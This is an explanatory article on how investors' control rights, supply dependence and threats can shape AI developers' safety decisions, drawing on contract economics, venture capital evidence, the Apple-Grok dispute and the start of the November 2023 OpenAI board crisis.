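# Investor control rights and safety decisions at frontier AI developers

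## Cash-flow rights, control rights and independent boards

Investor control rights are the powers over a company's decisions that investors get when they finance it, as distinct from their claims on its money. This distinction matters at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because some of them have raised very large sums while promising that people with no stake in the profits will make the final decision when safety and profit conflict. A safety decision is a choice to delay, restrict, test or release an AI system, or to refuse someone a use of it, because of possible harm. The term also covers appointing or removing the people who make that choice.

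Suppose a cloud-computing company owns 15% of an AI developer worth $100 billion, through shares that carry no votes. Its stake is worth $15 billion, but it cannot elect any directors. A trust that owns no shares and will never receive a dividend elects three of the five directors, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. The AI developer Anthropic has a trust of roughly this kind. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* describes a transfer of control to "financially disinterested outsiders" at both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI.

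The cloud company in this example holds cash-flow rights, which are claims on profits, sale proceeds or other payments. The trust holds control rights, which are powers to decide, to veto, or to appoint the people who decide. Ordinary shares carry both kinds of rights, but the two can be separated, so a large stake does not always bring much control. Hart and Moore (1990) note in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* that a firm wanting part of another firm's profit can always get it by contract. It needs ownership only if it also wants control over the other firm's assets.

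In 1958 Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that, without taxes or problems of incentives and information, the way a firm finances itself does not affect its value. On that view, debt and shares differ only in how they divide the cash. Later theories added managers who waste money on themselves, but Hart (2001) points out in *Financial Contracting* that a good pay scheme could deal with this whatever mix of debt and shares the firm had issued. Votes play no part in either account and become important only when contracts have gaps.

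### The forms control takes

Investors in a start-up can acquire influence over its decisions in several ways, and most deals combine a few of them.

| Form | What the holder can do |
|---|---|
| Votes | Elect directors and approve large steps such as a merger |
| Board seat | Help to choose the chief executive and settle strategy |
| Observer seat | Attend board meetings and read the papers, without voting |
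| Veto, or protective provision | Block a listed action, such as a sale of the company |
| Information rights | Receive accounts, budgets and other reports |
| Staged financing | Hold back the next instalment if the company misses a date or target, or acts without consent |
| Right of first refusal | Match an outsider's offer before the company or a shareholder accepts it |

Votes, board seats and vetoes are control rights in the strict sense. A veto is the narrowest of these, since an investor who can block a sale of the company still cannot order it to run a safety test. Vetoes are also common well beyond start-ups. *When Should Control Be Shared?* gives the examples of lenders who must approve asset sales and labour contracts that limit the use of new technology, and argues that such sharing can add value because it gives weight to interests other than management's. Observers and recipients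 of reports have no say in decisions, but they learn early what is planned. Staged financing is harder to classify, because an investor who can withhold the next instalment has no formal authority over a model's release but may still influence it.

### Why the contract cannot settle safety decisions in advance

A developer and its investors could agree that the developer will test every new model for dangerous abilities. They would then have to agree on which abilities to test for, what result counts as a failure, how long a delay may last, and who judges if the test turns out to be flawed. Some of the relevant abilities will be ones nobody had thought of at the signing. Hart's own example is a 1980 contract between a computer maker and a software firm, which would have needed a clause for the rise of the internet.

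Adding detail to a contract helps less than one might hope. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) discusses American governments' contracts with private prison companies. These cover food, hygiene, health care, work, education and recreation, but remain badly incomplete on guards' use of force and the quality of staff, where much of the potential for harm lies.

Residual control is economists' term for the power to decide matters that a contract leaves open. The idea comes from *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, in which Grossman and Hart (1986) divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the parties list, and residual rights, which cover everything else. On their account, owning an asset means holding the residual rights over it. If a publisher wants more copies than it ordered from a printer, and the contract doesn't cover a second run, the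 owner of the printing press decides whether to print them.

Residual control matters most when one side has become dependent on the other. Hart describes a power plant that locates beside a coal mine. Ten years later, ash in the coal proves expensive for the plant, and the contract does not rule it out. The mine can now charge a steep price for cleaner coal because the plant has no good alternative. Using the other side's dependence to extract better terms after it has committed itself is called hold-up. The plant could have protected itself by buying the mine. But then the mine's manager, who used to profit from her own ideas for running it, would need the plant's permission to try them and would have less reason to come up with any. Grossman and Hart conclude that transferring control always involves a trade-off, because the side that gains it invests more in the relationship while the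 side that loses it invests less.

Hart and Moore extend the argument from owners to employees. They treat ownership as the right to exclude people from an asset, and argue that people shape their efforts to suit whoever controls access to the asset they work with. Their example is a yacht with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon as its customer. Learning a new cuisine would cost the chef 100 and be worth 240 to the tycoon, but nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split would give him 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with him, because skippers are easy to replace. The chef then gets 120, so he learns the cuisine.

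AI researchers work with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and very large numbers of chips. A compute provider, the company that supplies those chips or the data centres that house them, has residual control over its own machines regardless of who owns the developer's shares. But Hart observes that buying the mine achieves little if its manager is indispensable, since she can hold up the new owner as well as the old one. Scarce researchers can likewise hold up whoever owns the assets they work with.

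### Control that shifts with a signal

Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, applied this reasoning to a founder and an investor. The founder has an idea and no money. The investor puts up the cost, C. Later on somebody must take a decision that the two could not describe when they signed, such as whether to carry on or shut down. The decision affects the project's cash, V, which the parties can divide between them. It also affects a private benefit, B, which only the founder enjoys: satisfaction in the work, reputation, the pursuit of a vision. If the founder keeps a fraction θ of the cash, then

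- the founder wants to maximise B + θV,
- the investor wants to maximise (1 − θ)V,
- the two of them together would do best by maximising B + V.

In Hart's numerical example, continuing a project is worth 100 to the founder personally, the founder receives 10% of the cash, and shutting down would save 200. Shutting down is better for the founder and investor combined, and an investor in control would do it. A founder in control would continue, because shutting down would mean giving up 100 to gain 20. If shutting down would save only 80, continuing is better for the two combined. A founder in control would continue, but an investor in control would still shut the project down.

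The founder and investor can sometimes resolve this by bargaining. When the founder is in charge and 200 is at stake, the investor can offer the founder a payment to stop, and any sum between 80 and 180 leaves both better off. When the investor is in charge and 80 is at stake, the founder would have to offer at least 72 but has no money. The allocation of control matters because the founder cannot make that payment.

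The investor must also be willing to sign. Suppose the two situations are equally likely, and call the one where shutting down saves more the bad state. Shutting down always leaves 300 in cash, so carrying on leaves 100 in the bad state and 220 in the good one. The project costs 260 and, for simplicity, the investor takes all the cash.

| Who has control | Investor gets in the bad state | Investor gets in the good state | Average | Outcome |
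|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | At most 200, after paying the founder 100 to stop | 220 | At most 210 | The investor refuses to fund the project |
| Investor | 300 | 300 | 300 | The project goes ahead, but in the good state the investor destroys a benefit of 100 to save 80 |
| Investor in the bad state, founder in the good one | 300 | 220 | 260 | The project goes ahead and both decisions are right |

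Shifting control gives the investor just enough to break even and protects the founder's aims where they are worth protecting. A court cannot observe a "state", but it can observe earnings or net worth. Goldstein explains in *Financial Contracting*, a set of lecture notes, that such a verifiable signal gets the parties very close to the best outcome if it tracks the true state well. Parties can sometimes align their interests by varying the split of the cash instead of shifting control, and Vauhkonen (2002) showed in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting* that Aghion and Bolton's main conclusion holds only under an additional condition.

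### When the people at risk have not signed

A founder's non-monetary aim might be to prevent harm to others, which could count as a private benefit without any change to Aghion and Bolton's model. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, reports that he and Aghion first modelled the conflict as a difference of belief about which investments were wise. He says they switched to private benefits because colleagues thought one unorthodox assumption per paper was enough. The earlier version would fit rather well where founders and investors disagree about how dangerous an AI model is.

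But B + V is the right total only if everyone affected is a party to the deal. Suppose a delay would cost an AI developer $80 million and spare the public an expected $100 million of harm, so that delay is better by $20 million overall. An investor with 90% of the cash-flow rights would lose $72 million by waiting, and so releases at once. A founder with the other 10% would lose only $8 million. If the founder gives the public's losses half the weight of personal losses, avoiding the harm is worth $50 million to the founder, so the founder waits.

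The investor and the founder then bargain over release. The investor would gain $72 million from it and the founder needs only $42 million to agree, so any payment in between benefits them both, while the public bears the $100 million loss. Bargaining moves the parties towards the efficient decision in Aghion and Bolton's setting, but it moves them away from it here because the public has no part in the bargaining.

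This is the best economic argument for mission guardians, meaning directors or trustees whom investors do not appoint and who may put a public mission ahead of profit. A trustee who cannot accept the payment cannot take that deal. (An investor can still offer or withhold money that the company itself needs, which is a different kind of pressure.)

There is also no obvious number that could trigger a transfer of control to the guardians, because danger is harder to verify than earnings. Financial triggers may even give control to the wrong party. A conventional contract would hand control to investors when a developer is running out of money, which is also when the developer has the strongest reason to release early. This is an inference from the model, and nobody has measured how often it happens.

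Prisons are again the closest case in the literature. The government signs the contract on society's behalf and can renegotiate it, but Hart still finds that a private contractor has too strong an incentive to look for savings that lower quality. He cites evidence of more violence in private prisons. A nonprofit operator would have less incentive to make such savings, but he doubts that this fully solves the problem, since a nonprofit can spend the savings on higher salaries. The public is in an even weaker position in a private deal between an AI developer and its investors, because no one signs on its behalf unless the company arranges for someone to do so.

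### Holding the right and making the decision

Guardians who have the right to decide may not be the ones who decide in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective influence over decisions. The gap between them comes from unequal information. A board can always overrule its managers, but if the managers know far more and want roughly similar things, overruling them is likely to produce a worse decision, so the board approves what they propose.

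In the model a principal (here, the board) finds out for itself what each option is worth with probability E, and an agent (the management) does so with probability e. An informed board picks its own favourite option, worth B to it. (This B is the board's payoff, not a founder's private benefit.) An uninformed board accepts an informed management's proposal, worth αB on average, where α measures how far the two sides' interests agree. The board's expected payoff is therefore

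EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the cost of finding out.

If directors inform themselves in 20% of cases and managers in 90%, the board's own choice prevails in 20% of cases and management's in 72%, even though management has no formal authority. In the other 8%, neither side knows enough to propose anything.

Approving a proposal one doesn't understand is sensible only while α is positive. If management's preferred option could seriously harm the public, a guardian who knows nothing about it would do better to refuse. But a board that refuses everything it cannot assess will soon put the company out of business, and most proposals are harmless, so boards find it hard to avoid a habit of approval.

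Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give managers more real authority, including overload and urgency. Directors who wait for the finished annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it. A release date set by a competitor's launch would put a board in much the same position. Closer supervision also has a drawback. Subordinates who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding things out, and they may also pass on less of what they know if their interests diverge enough from their supervisors'. This is a risk for a safety board that depends on the company's researchers for test results.

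Investors' formal control can also differ from their actual influence. Dessein's *Information and Control in Ventures and Alliances* presents a financing model in which investors take more formal control, but interfere less, when the entrepreneur knows much more than they do. A long list of investor rights is therefore weak evidence of investor influence over any particular decision.

### What venture capital contracts contain

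The best evidence on how investors divide these rights in practice comes from Kaplan and Stromberg (2003), who obtained the terms of 213 investments made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999 from 14 American venture capital firms. They also collected business plans and the investors' own analyses where these existed. For each financing round, they recorded who held the claims on the company's value, the votes, the board seats and the liquidation rights, and what would change any of these.

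The investors typically held about half of the claims on the company's value, the founders about 30% and others the rest. Investors had a voting majority in 53% of rounds if the founders met all their targets, and in 69% if they met none. The typical board had six members. Investors had a majority of seats in 25% of cases, founders in 14%, and neither side in 61%. Where neither side had a majority, "outsiders" often held the deciding votes. Kaplan and Stromberg define outsiders as directors whom the investors and founders chose by mutual agreement.

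Control also depended on later events, much as Aghion and Bolton had suggested. In 18% of rounds, the voting majority could change hands depending on performance, for instance if earnings fell below an agreed level. Investors held back part of the promised money in nearly 15% of rounds, and in two cases they paid only 5% at the outset. About 9% of rounds contained a non-financial condition, and Hart mentions founders who earned a larger share if the US drug regulator approved the product. This leaves limited room for safety conditions, since a contract could presumably also depend on an outside body's assessment of an AI model.

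Investors usually gave up their extra control rights if the company did well. In 95% of financing rounds, their special shares would convert automatically into ordinary ones if the company listed on a stock exchange on good enough terms, typically at a share price at least three times what they had paid. They then lost their extra board, voting and liquidation rights and kept only the rights of ordinary shareholders.

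These findings fit the theory, but they may be of limited use for understanding AI developers. Kaplan and Stromberg's sample was not random, since they had existing relationships with the firms, and it covers 59% of the rounds that the companies are known to have completed. The median round was $4.5 million. More importantly, Kaplan and Stromberg treat venture capitalists as investors who care about returns and get little else from control. That description doesn't fit a strategic investor, which has a business interest in the company beyond the return on its shares. Weiss argues that the large technology firms behind many AI start-ups care more about early access to technology and talent, or about markets for their own products. Such an investor may accept a smaller share of the profit, or no votes, and still have strong views about what the company releases and when.

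### Legal forms, and three meanings of "independent"

Companies that want to protect a mission have mostly used three legal devices, with quite different effects. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The form changes what directors owe and to whom, but not who elects them, so shareholders with enough votes can still replace a board if they dislike the balance it strikes. Weiss thinks the form adds only modest legal protection, because directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already justify spending on safety as good for long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them.

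A controlling nonprofit does change who makes decisions. It has no shareholders to pay, and its board can choose the people who run the subsidiary business. OpenAI's commercial business began under an arrangement like this. A purpose trust has a similar effect. Its trustees hold their powers to serve a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries, as in a family trust. In a summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), Weiss calls Anthropic's trust a "bespoke purpose trust". Founders can combine such structures, as Anthropic did with its trust and public benefit corporation.

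All of these arrangements rely on independent people, but "independent" can mean at least three things. Directors are independent of management if they don't work for the company or owe their seats to its executives. They are independent of investors if no investor appointed them or can remove them. They are financially independent if they have no shares, options or business dealings whose value depends on how the company does. A retired banker whom a venture fund puts on the board may be fully independent of management but not at all independent of investors. An academic who owns no shares and joined at the founder's invitation may be largely independent of investors but not of management. Kaplan and Stromberg's "outsiders" needed the approval of both founders and investors, which probably made them acceptable to both sides but not independent of either.

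For safety decisions, freedom from financial interest is the most demanding of these. It addresses the side payment in the delayed-release example, but not the information problem. Weiss distinguishes problems of conflict, where a director puts profit ahead of safety, from problems of competence, where a well-meaning director fails to see the danger, and suspects that outsiders with fewer conflicts will often be less able to recognise danger. The argument is theoretical, and Weiss declines to generalise from OpenAI and Anthropic because two companies are too few. Even a well-informed director who is independent in every sense may have to choose between giving way and watching the company fail for lack of money or computing power.

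## How a party without votes can change a safety decision

A cloud company that owns 15% of an AI developer but has no votes cannot dismiss a board that wants to delay a new model. But it may still be able to harm the developer for delaying, by refusing consent to another step the developer needs to take, withholding money or computing power, or hiring away the people who build the models.

### Vetoes, supplies and staff

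A veto can influence a safety decision even if it doesn't cover model releases. Suppose a lab will run out of cash in June and needs an investor's consent to issue new shares. The investor can offer its consent in exchange for an earlier release. Refusing is lawful, and it does the investor little harm until the lab runs short. A veto over new shares also strengthens any threat to withhold money, because the investor can stop the lab from replacing that money with someone else's.

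Venture capitalists have long used staged financing to influence companies. Weiss gives the example of an investor who will pay the next instalment only if a start-up speeds up the release of a potentially unsafe product. The start-up can look for money elsewhere, but Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005), in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication*, point out that a refusal by existing investors sends a bad signal to everyone else and in practice usually means that the company shuts down. For a lab, the damage might depend on whether outsiders know the reason, because they would learn less about the quality of its technology from a refusal over a safety delay than from an unexplained one.

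Fluck and colleagues also built a computer model of a founder who raises money in two stages. If the first investor can dictate the terms of the second stage, the founder expects a smaller share and puts in less effort. In many of their simulations, both sides do better if the investor pays everything at the start, even though the founder will then continue some hopeless projects. They do better still if new investors join the second stage on competitive terms. A lab with several serious bidders for its next round should therefore be harder for an investor to pressure.

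An investor may stage financing without bad intentions, to guard against hold-up by the founder. If the investor pays everything in advance, the founder can demand a larger share once the money is spent. Neher (1999), in *Staged Financing*, shows that paying in stages reduces this risk because the early investment creates collateral for the later rounds.

Computing power resembles money in some respects, but a lab may find it harder to replace quickly. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978), the classic paper on hold-up, shows how alternatives limit what one side can extract from the other. In its example, a publisher rents a printing press for $5,500 a day. The press costs its owner $1,500 a day to run and would net $1,000 a day elsewhere. Once it is installed, the owner is better off accepting any rent above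 $2,500 than moving it, so the publisher can force the rent down by up to $3,000 a day. If a second publisher at the same site would pay $3,500, the first can force it down by only $2,000.

The press owner can threaten the publisher as well. Even a short interruption hurts a newspaper, so a threat to remove the press is credible although removing it would be illegal and a court might forbid it. Klein and colleagues think this may be why newspapers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who could wait and use a printer anywhere in the country, generally did not. A lab in the middle of a large training run, or with millions of customers to serve, is more like the newspaper. A good supply contract helps, but winning in court two years later won't bring back the customers the lab has lost.

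Hiring the staff works differently, because the project can continue under another employer. Microsoft's offer of jobs to OpenAI's employees in November 2023 would have allowed this. The board keeps its authority over the old lab but loses much of its influence over what the researchers build. People inside a lab can have the same leverage. Weiss observes that a valuable founder who threatens to leave over safety policy can endanger a start-up as much as an investor who withholds funds.

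Staff don't always want faster development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories did not threaten to resign, and they addressed a government, not their employers. But a board that wanted to delay a model might have the support of many of its researchers, which would make an outside job offer to staff less of a threat to the board's decision.

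### What strategic investors stand to lose

A purely financial investor loses from a delay only what its shares lose in value. For a strategic investor the sum is more complicated. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how a large cloud company buys shares in a lab, which then spends the money on the same company's computers. Suppose a three-month delay takes $1 billion off a lab's value. An investor with 15% loses $150 million. If that investor is also the lab's cloud supplier, and the lab would have spent $600 million on running the new model at a profit margin of 50%, the investor loses another $300 million. Its total loss is then three times that of a financial investor with the same stake. (The difference shrinks if the lab spends the money anyway, on testing or on its older models.)

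Returns on shares may not be investors' main consideration. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture capital units in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones. This is also a reason to doubt that capping investors' profits would make them patient.

An investor's strategic interests can have the opposite effect if it competes with the lab. *A theory of strategic venture investing* (Hellmann, 2002) models a founder choosing between an independent venture capitalist and a corporation with its own aims. If the start-up's product complements the corporation's, the founder should take the corporation's money. If the product is a mild substitute that takes some of the corporation's sales, the founder does better with the venture capitalist, because the corporation may offer too little support or use its control for its own ends. If the product is a strong substitute, the founder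 should raise money from a syndicate of several investors.

A lab may buy computing power from an investor while selling a chatbot that competes with the investor's own. A safety delay then costs the investor cloud revenue but gives its chatbot more time to catch up, and an outsider would struggle to tell which effect matters more to the investor. The investor might even welcome the delay for competitive reasons.

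Masulis and Nahata (2007), in *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors*, tested Hellmann's ideas on start-ups that had corporate investors and later went public. Using a product directory and the start-ups' prospectuses, they classed 45% of the corporate investors as potential competitors of the start-up. Founders seem to have known the danger, since they gave competitors a smaller share of board seats than complementary investors, even allowing for the size of the investment. They also kept more seats for insiders and charged competitors more for their shares. Corporations that led the investment got a board seat in about 70% of cases, while traditional venture capitalists who led almost always got one.

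Masulis and Nahata suggest that start-ups take a rival's money because they are often in a hurry, a famous investor's name reassures customers, and selling shares at a higher price lets founders give up less of the company. Their sample excludes start-ups that never listed, so it may make founders' judgement look better than it was. Limiting a rival's board seats would do little to protect a lab that runs its models on the rival's machines.

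### When a threat works

A small model can show when pressure of this kind should succeed. A board wants to delay a release. It values the delay at b, after allowing for the ordinary costs of waiting. An investor threatens to do something that would cost the lab d, by the board's own reckoning. The delay costs the investor L, and carrying out the threat would cost it c. Then

- the board yields if d > b,
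- the threat is credible if c < L and carrying it out would reverse the delay.

Let b = 6, L = 4 and c = 2. The units are arbitrary, and the board's figures don't have to be comparable with the investor's because each side considers only its own figures.

| Situation | Value of the delay (b) | Loss if the threat is carried out (d) | What the board does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab has other suppliers | 6 | 3 | Keeps the delay |
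| The lab has a single supplier | 6 | 8 | Yields |
| The staff would leave and continue 80% of the work elsewhere | 1.2 | 3 | Yields |

If other suppliers are available, the lab loses 3 while it switches, and a delay worth 6 justifies that loss. If there is only one supplier, the lab would lose 8, so the board gives up the delay. The investor's formal rights and the board's concern for safety are the same in both cases. The only difference is the lab's outside option, which is what it can get if it walks away from the investor.

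If the staff would leave, the threat works by making the delay less useful. When 80% of the work would continue under another employer, the board's delay prevents only 20% of the harm it was meant to prevent, and its value falls from 6 to 1.2. The board would accept a loss of 3 to keep the delay if the staff would stay, but that loss is now greater than the delay's value. If less than 50% of the work would continue elsewhere, the delay is still worth more than 3 and the board keeps it.

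To work, the threat must reverse the delay. An investor who cuts off a lab's chips loses 2, and if the lab then collapses or simply waits, the investor still has no release. The threat is therefore stronger if the lab's losses build up week by week than if they come all at once, because the board can still save something by giving in. Offering the staff jobs avoids this problem because the work resumes whether or not the board changes its mind. If the investor recovers 80% of its own loss this way, it saves 3.2 and gives up 2.

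Weiss considers a harsher case, in which the investor will close the start-up unless it releases a product immediately, and the person in control cares only about society's welfare. A safety feature would add 10 to the product's social value. If the product is worth 5 without the feature, the controller releases it that way, because 5 is better than nothing, and society loses the 10 the feature would have added. If it is worth −5 without the feature, the controller lets the company close, and society loses a product that would have been worth 5 with the feature. If it is worth −15, it isn't worth releasing even with the feature, so the investor's threat doesn't change the decision. A controller who gives way may therefore sincerely care about society's welfare. Only someone determined to minimise risk above all else would be immune to the pressure, and Weiss thinks such a person would also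 block products that do more good than harm.

But the example assumes that the investor would follow through. Closing the company would destroy the investor's own stake without getting the product to market, so in a single dispute the controller might be wise to ignore the threat.

Most investors and labs expect to deal with each other again, which changes the calculation on both sides. An investor may carry out a threat even when it is too late to reverse the current delay, to discourage the next one. With the numbers above, losing 2 now is worthwhile if it has a better than even chance of avoiding a loss of 4 later. The board has a similar reason to resist. If giving way now would invite another demand of the same size, and standing firm would prevent it, the board has 12 at stake instead of 6. It should then hold out even against a single supplier that can impose a loss of 8.

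Reputation usually restrains the investor. Other start-ups may avoid a supplier that has cut off a customer, and Klein and colleagues regard this loss of future business as a major part of what keeps companies honest where contracts have gaps. If this loss adds 3 to the cost of carrying out the threat, c rises to 5, which exceeds L, and the threat is no longer credible. Klein acknowledged in a later paper, quoted in Organizations and Markets' *That Great Klein (1996) Paper* (2009), that a business relationship enforces itself only within a certain range, because each side has only so much reputation to lose. If a much longer delay raised L to 7, L would exceed c and the threat would be credible again.

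Strategic aims may affect c as well as L. Arping and Falconieri (2009), in *Strategic versus Financial Investors*, argue that an investor with strategic objectives finds it harder to commit to ending a disappointing project, because it has other reasons to want the project. A cloud company that stops supplying a lab loses a large customer and reduces the value of its own shares in the lab. So the investors that a delay would hurt most may also lose the most by punishing it, and we can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

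The model also assumes that the board makes the decision, which may overstate the board's role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only three of twelve developers had board-level oversight of risk through a committee or similar arrangement, and that chief executives had considerable discretion in most decisions about whether to go ahead. If the chief executive in effect decides, b is the value that person puts on a delay. It may be much lower than the value the board would put on it, especially if the chief executive owns shares or has promised investors a launch date.

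### Giving way in advance

If the board knows that d is 8 and b is 6, it can work out that it would lose the dispute, and can drop the delay before anyone objects or makes a threat. Management may not even propose the delay to the board.

Much of the harm from hold-up occurs before anyone makes a demand, and *The holdup game* (2020) defines it by the investments that people don't make. The chef on the skipper's yacht never learned the new cuisine, and the founder in the two-stage financing model works less hard. Safety researchers may also put in less effort if they expect the board to give way.

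Anticipating such a threat can also lead a lab to protect its independence. Klein and colleagues mention publishers who pay for standby printing facilities that they would not otherwise need. A lab could similarly sign up a second cloud supplier or keep a year's cash in reserve. In the model, a second supplier that reduces d from 8 to 3 allows the board to keep a delay worth 6. If the investor carried out its threat, the lab would lose 3 while it switched suppliers, but it would still be 3 better off than if it had given way. The second supplier would be worth up to 3 if such a dispute were certain, and much less if one were unlikely.

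The absence of recorded threats from investors is weak evidence that a lab's board is free of their influence. A lab that depends completely on one investor might never receive a threat because it never does anything the investor dislikes, and a lab whose investors take no interest in its safety decisions will not receive one either.

Finding no record of a threat, though, barely changes the probability that a board is dependent, so it isn't a sign of hidden pressure. Suppose 90% of dependent boards leave no such record, against 95% of independent ones. An observer who thought the two equally likely should lower the probability that the board is dependent from 50% to about 49% after finding no record. A claim that a board gave way in advance needs separate evidence, such as a draft plan for a longer test with a note that the main supplier wouldn't accept it. A change in behaviour after the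 lab found a second supplier would also support the claim, provided nothing else important had changed at the same time.

### When the investor wants more caution

So far the investor has wanted an earlier release, but some investors have good reasons to want a later one. Legal liability alone may not worry a shareholder much, because it can normally lose no more than it invested. An investor that also sells the lab's model to its own customers has more to lose, since those customers may sue it or leave if the model does something harmful. It can use threats to delay a release in the same way that another investor might use them to speed one up. If the board values an immediate release at 3 and the investor can impose a loss of 8 if it goes ahead, the board waits.

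Large pension funds and asset managers have another reason for caution. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that these funds own shares in nearly every large company, including those that use AI for lending, hiring or medical diagnosis, so the funds can't hedge against errors that spread across all of them. For example, a fund might have $1 billion in a lab and $100 billion in other companies. An early release would add 5%, or $50 million, to the value of its stake in the lab. If the release also carries a 1% chance of an accident that takes 10% off everything else, the expected loss on the fund's other holdings is $100 million, and it should prefer to wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues nevertheless think that investors have so far "priced speed, not risk". Funds may not act on their interest in caution, particularly if their managers' bonuses depend on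 this year's returns.

Apple's dispute with Elon Musk's AI company xAI shows how a threat can lead to more caution. Apple acted as the operator of the App Store, not as an investor. In early 2026, people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and, in some cases, minors. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple decided that the Grok app and the social network X both broke its rules, and asked for a plan to moderate content. It rejected a first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". After reviewing further versions, it was largely satisfied with X but not with Grok. It warned that it might remove Grok from the store, then approved a later version of Grok.

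This fits the model well. Removal would have cut xAI off from its main route to iPhone users, while Apple could do without one app. The threat also stayed private until April, when news outlets, including MacRumors in *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026), reported on a letter Apple had sent to three US senators. Without that letter, outsiders would have seen only a confusing series of changes to Grok.

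### Evidence of a right, of pressure and of a changed decision

Claims about investor influence often run together three things that need separate evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The investor held a right | A contract, charter or licence that was in force at the time | Whether the investor ever used it |
| The investor applied pressure | A message, minutes or testimony that link a threat or offer to the safety decision | Whether the board would have made the same choice anyway |
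| The decision changed because of it | A record of what the board had planned, a different outcome after the pressure, and no better explanation for the change | How far the change affected safety |

A later claim can be true even if an earlier one is false. A company can apply pressure without any contractual right, for example by offering jobs to a lab's staff. A refusal to continue funding isn't always pressure over safety, because the investor may have run out of money or lost faith in the product.

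Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a strict standard for people who are supposed to be able to stop an AI system. They treat a power that nobody has used or tested as only a claim, and would rather count the decisions that changed after a challenge. That standard is sensible when a lab wants credit for having a safety officer, but it is too strict for an investor's veto, which might influence a board for years without anyone using it. They also propose that labs record each important decision before acting on it, along with who objected and what happened to the objection. This would be useful in both cases because it would preserve a record of the original plan, which outsiders usually lack.

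In the Grok case there is good evidence for all three claims. Apple's rules gave it the right to remove the app, its letter describes the warning, and xAI submitted a version that Apple accepted after rejecting earlier ones. The reason for the change is less clear. A letter published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden shows that senators were pressing Apple and Google at the time, and advocacy groups were also demanding the apps' removal. Both xAI and Apple may have been responding partly to this pressure. The rejected updates are the best evidence that Apple itself made a difference, because xAI offered less until Apple asked for more. Even so, NBC News found that users could still get round some of the new restrictions.

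Suppose a lab announces a three-month delay on Monday, hears from its main supplier on Wednesday and releases the model on Friday. The timing makes the supplier the most likely cause of the reversal, but much less likely if the lab's researchers discovered on Thursday that the alarming result behind the delay came from a faulty test. Few disputes will leave such a clear sequence of events.

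## OpenAI, November 2023: a board removes its chief executive and gives way

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Investors had no vote on either the dismissal or the reinstatement.

### Who held which rights

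OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and found that donations could not pay for large models. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit to raise money from investors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, describe several layers of companies between the two, all ultimately controlled by the nonprofit's board. The board chose its own successors.

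The board had nearly every formal power it could need to protect OpenAI's mission. The directors could dismiss the chief executive or stop a release. They also decided when OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's licence would not cover such a system. No investor could appoint or remove a director.

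Three of the six directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, were independent: the researcher Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the website Quora. The board once had nine members, but three had left and not been replaced, so four votes were now enough to remove Altman.

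OpenAI capped its investors' returns. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft was by far the largest funder, and Quartz (2026) lists its investments as $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on this $13 billion. According to GeekWire, a footnote showed that figure increasing by 20% a year from 2025, which would roughly double it within four years.

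A profit ceiling of this kind reduces an investor's interest in enormous profits but not in avoiding a collapse. In November 2023 Microsoft had not yet earned back its investment, so it stood to lose as much from a crisis as an investor with no ceiling.

Microsoft had a priority claim on OpenAI's profits but no say over its board, and the directors dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft. People had confused the claim on profits with control from the start. Fortune (2023), which had seen documents from the $10 billion deal, wrote that Altman's team would effectively hand over control of OpenAI to Microsoft until OpenAI had earned enough to pay it.

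Microsoft did have residual control over the computers. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's cloud at reduced prices and had no comparable supplier. Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that the company could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had taken "a massive dependency" on OpenAI for its core technology. Each company could hurt the other, like the power plant and the coal mine beside it.

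### From Friday to Tuesday

Four directors voted for the removal on Friday: Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. The board gave one reason in its announcement, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and the directors added almost nothing to it over the following days.

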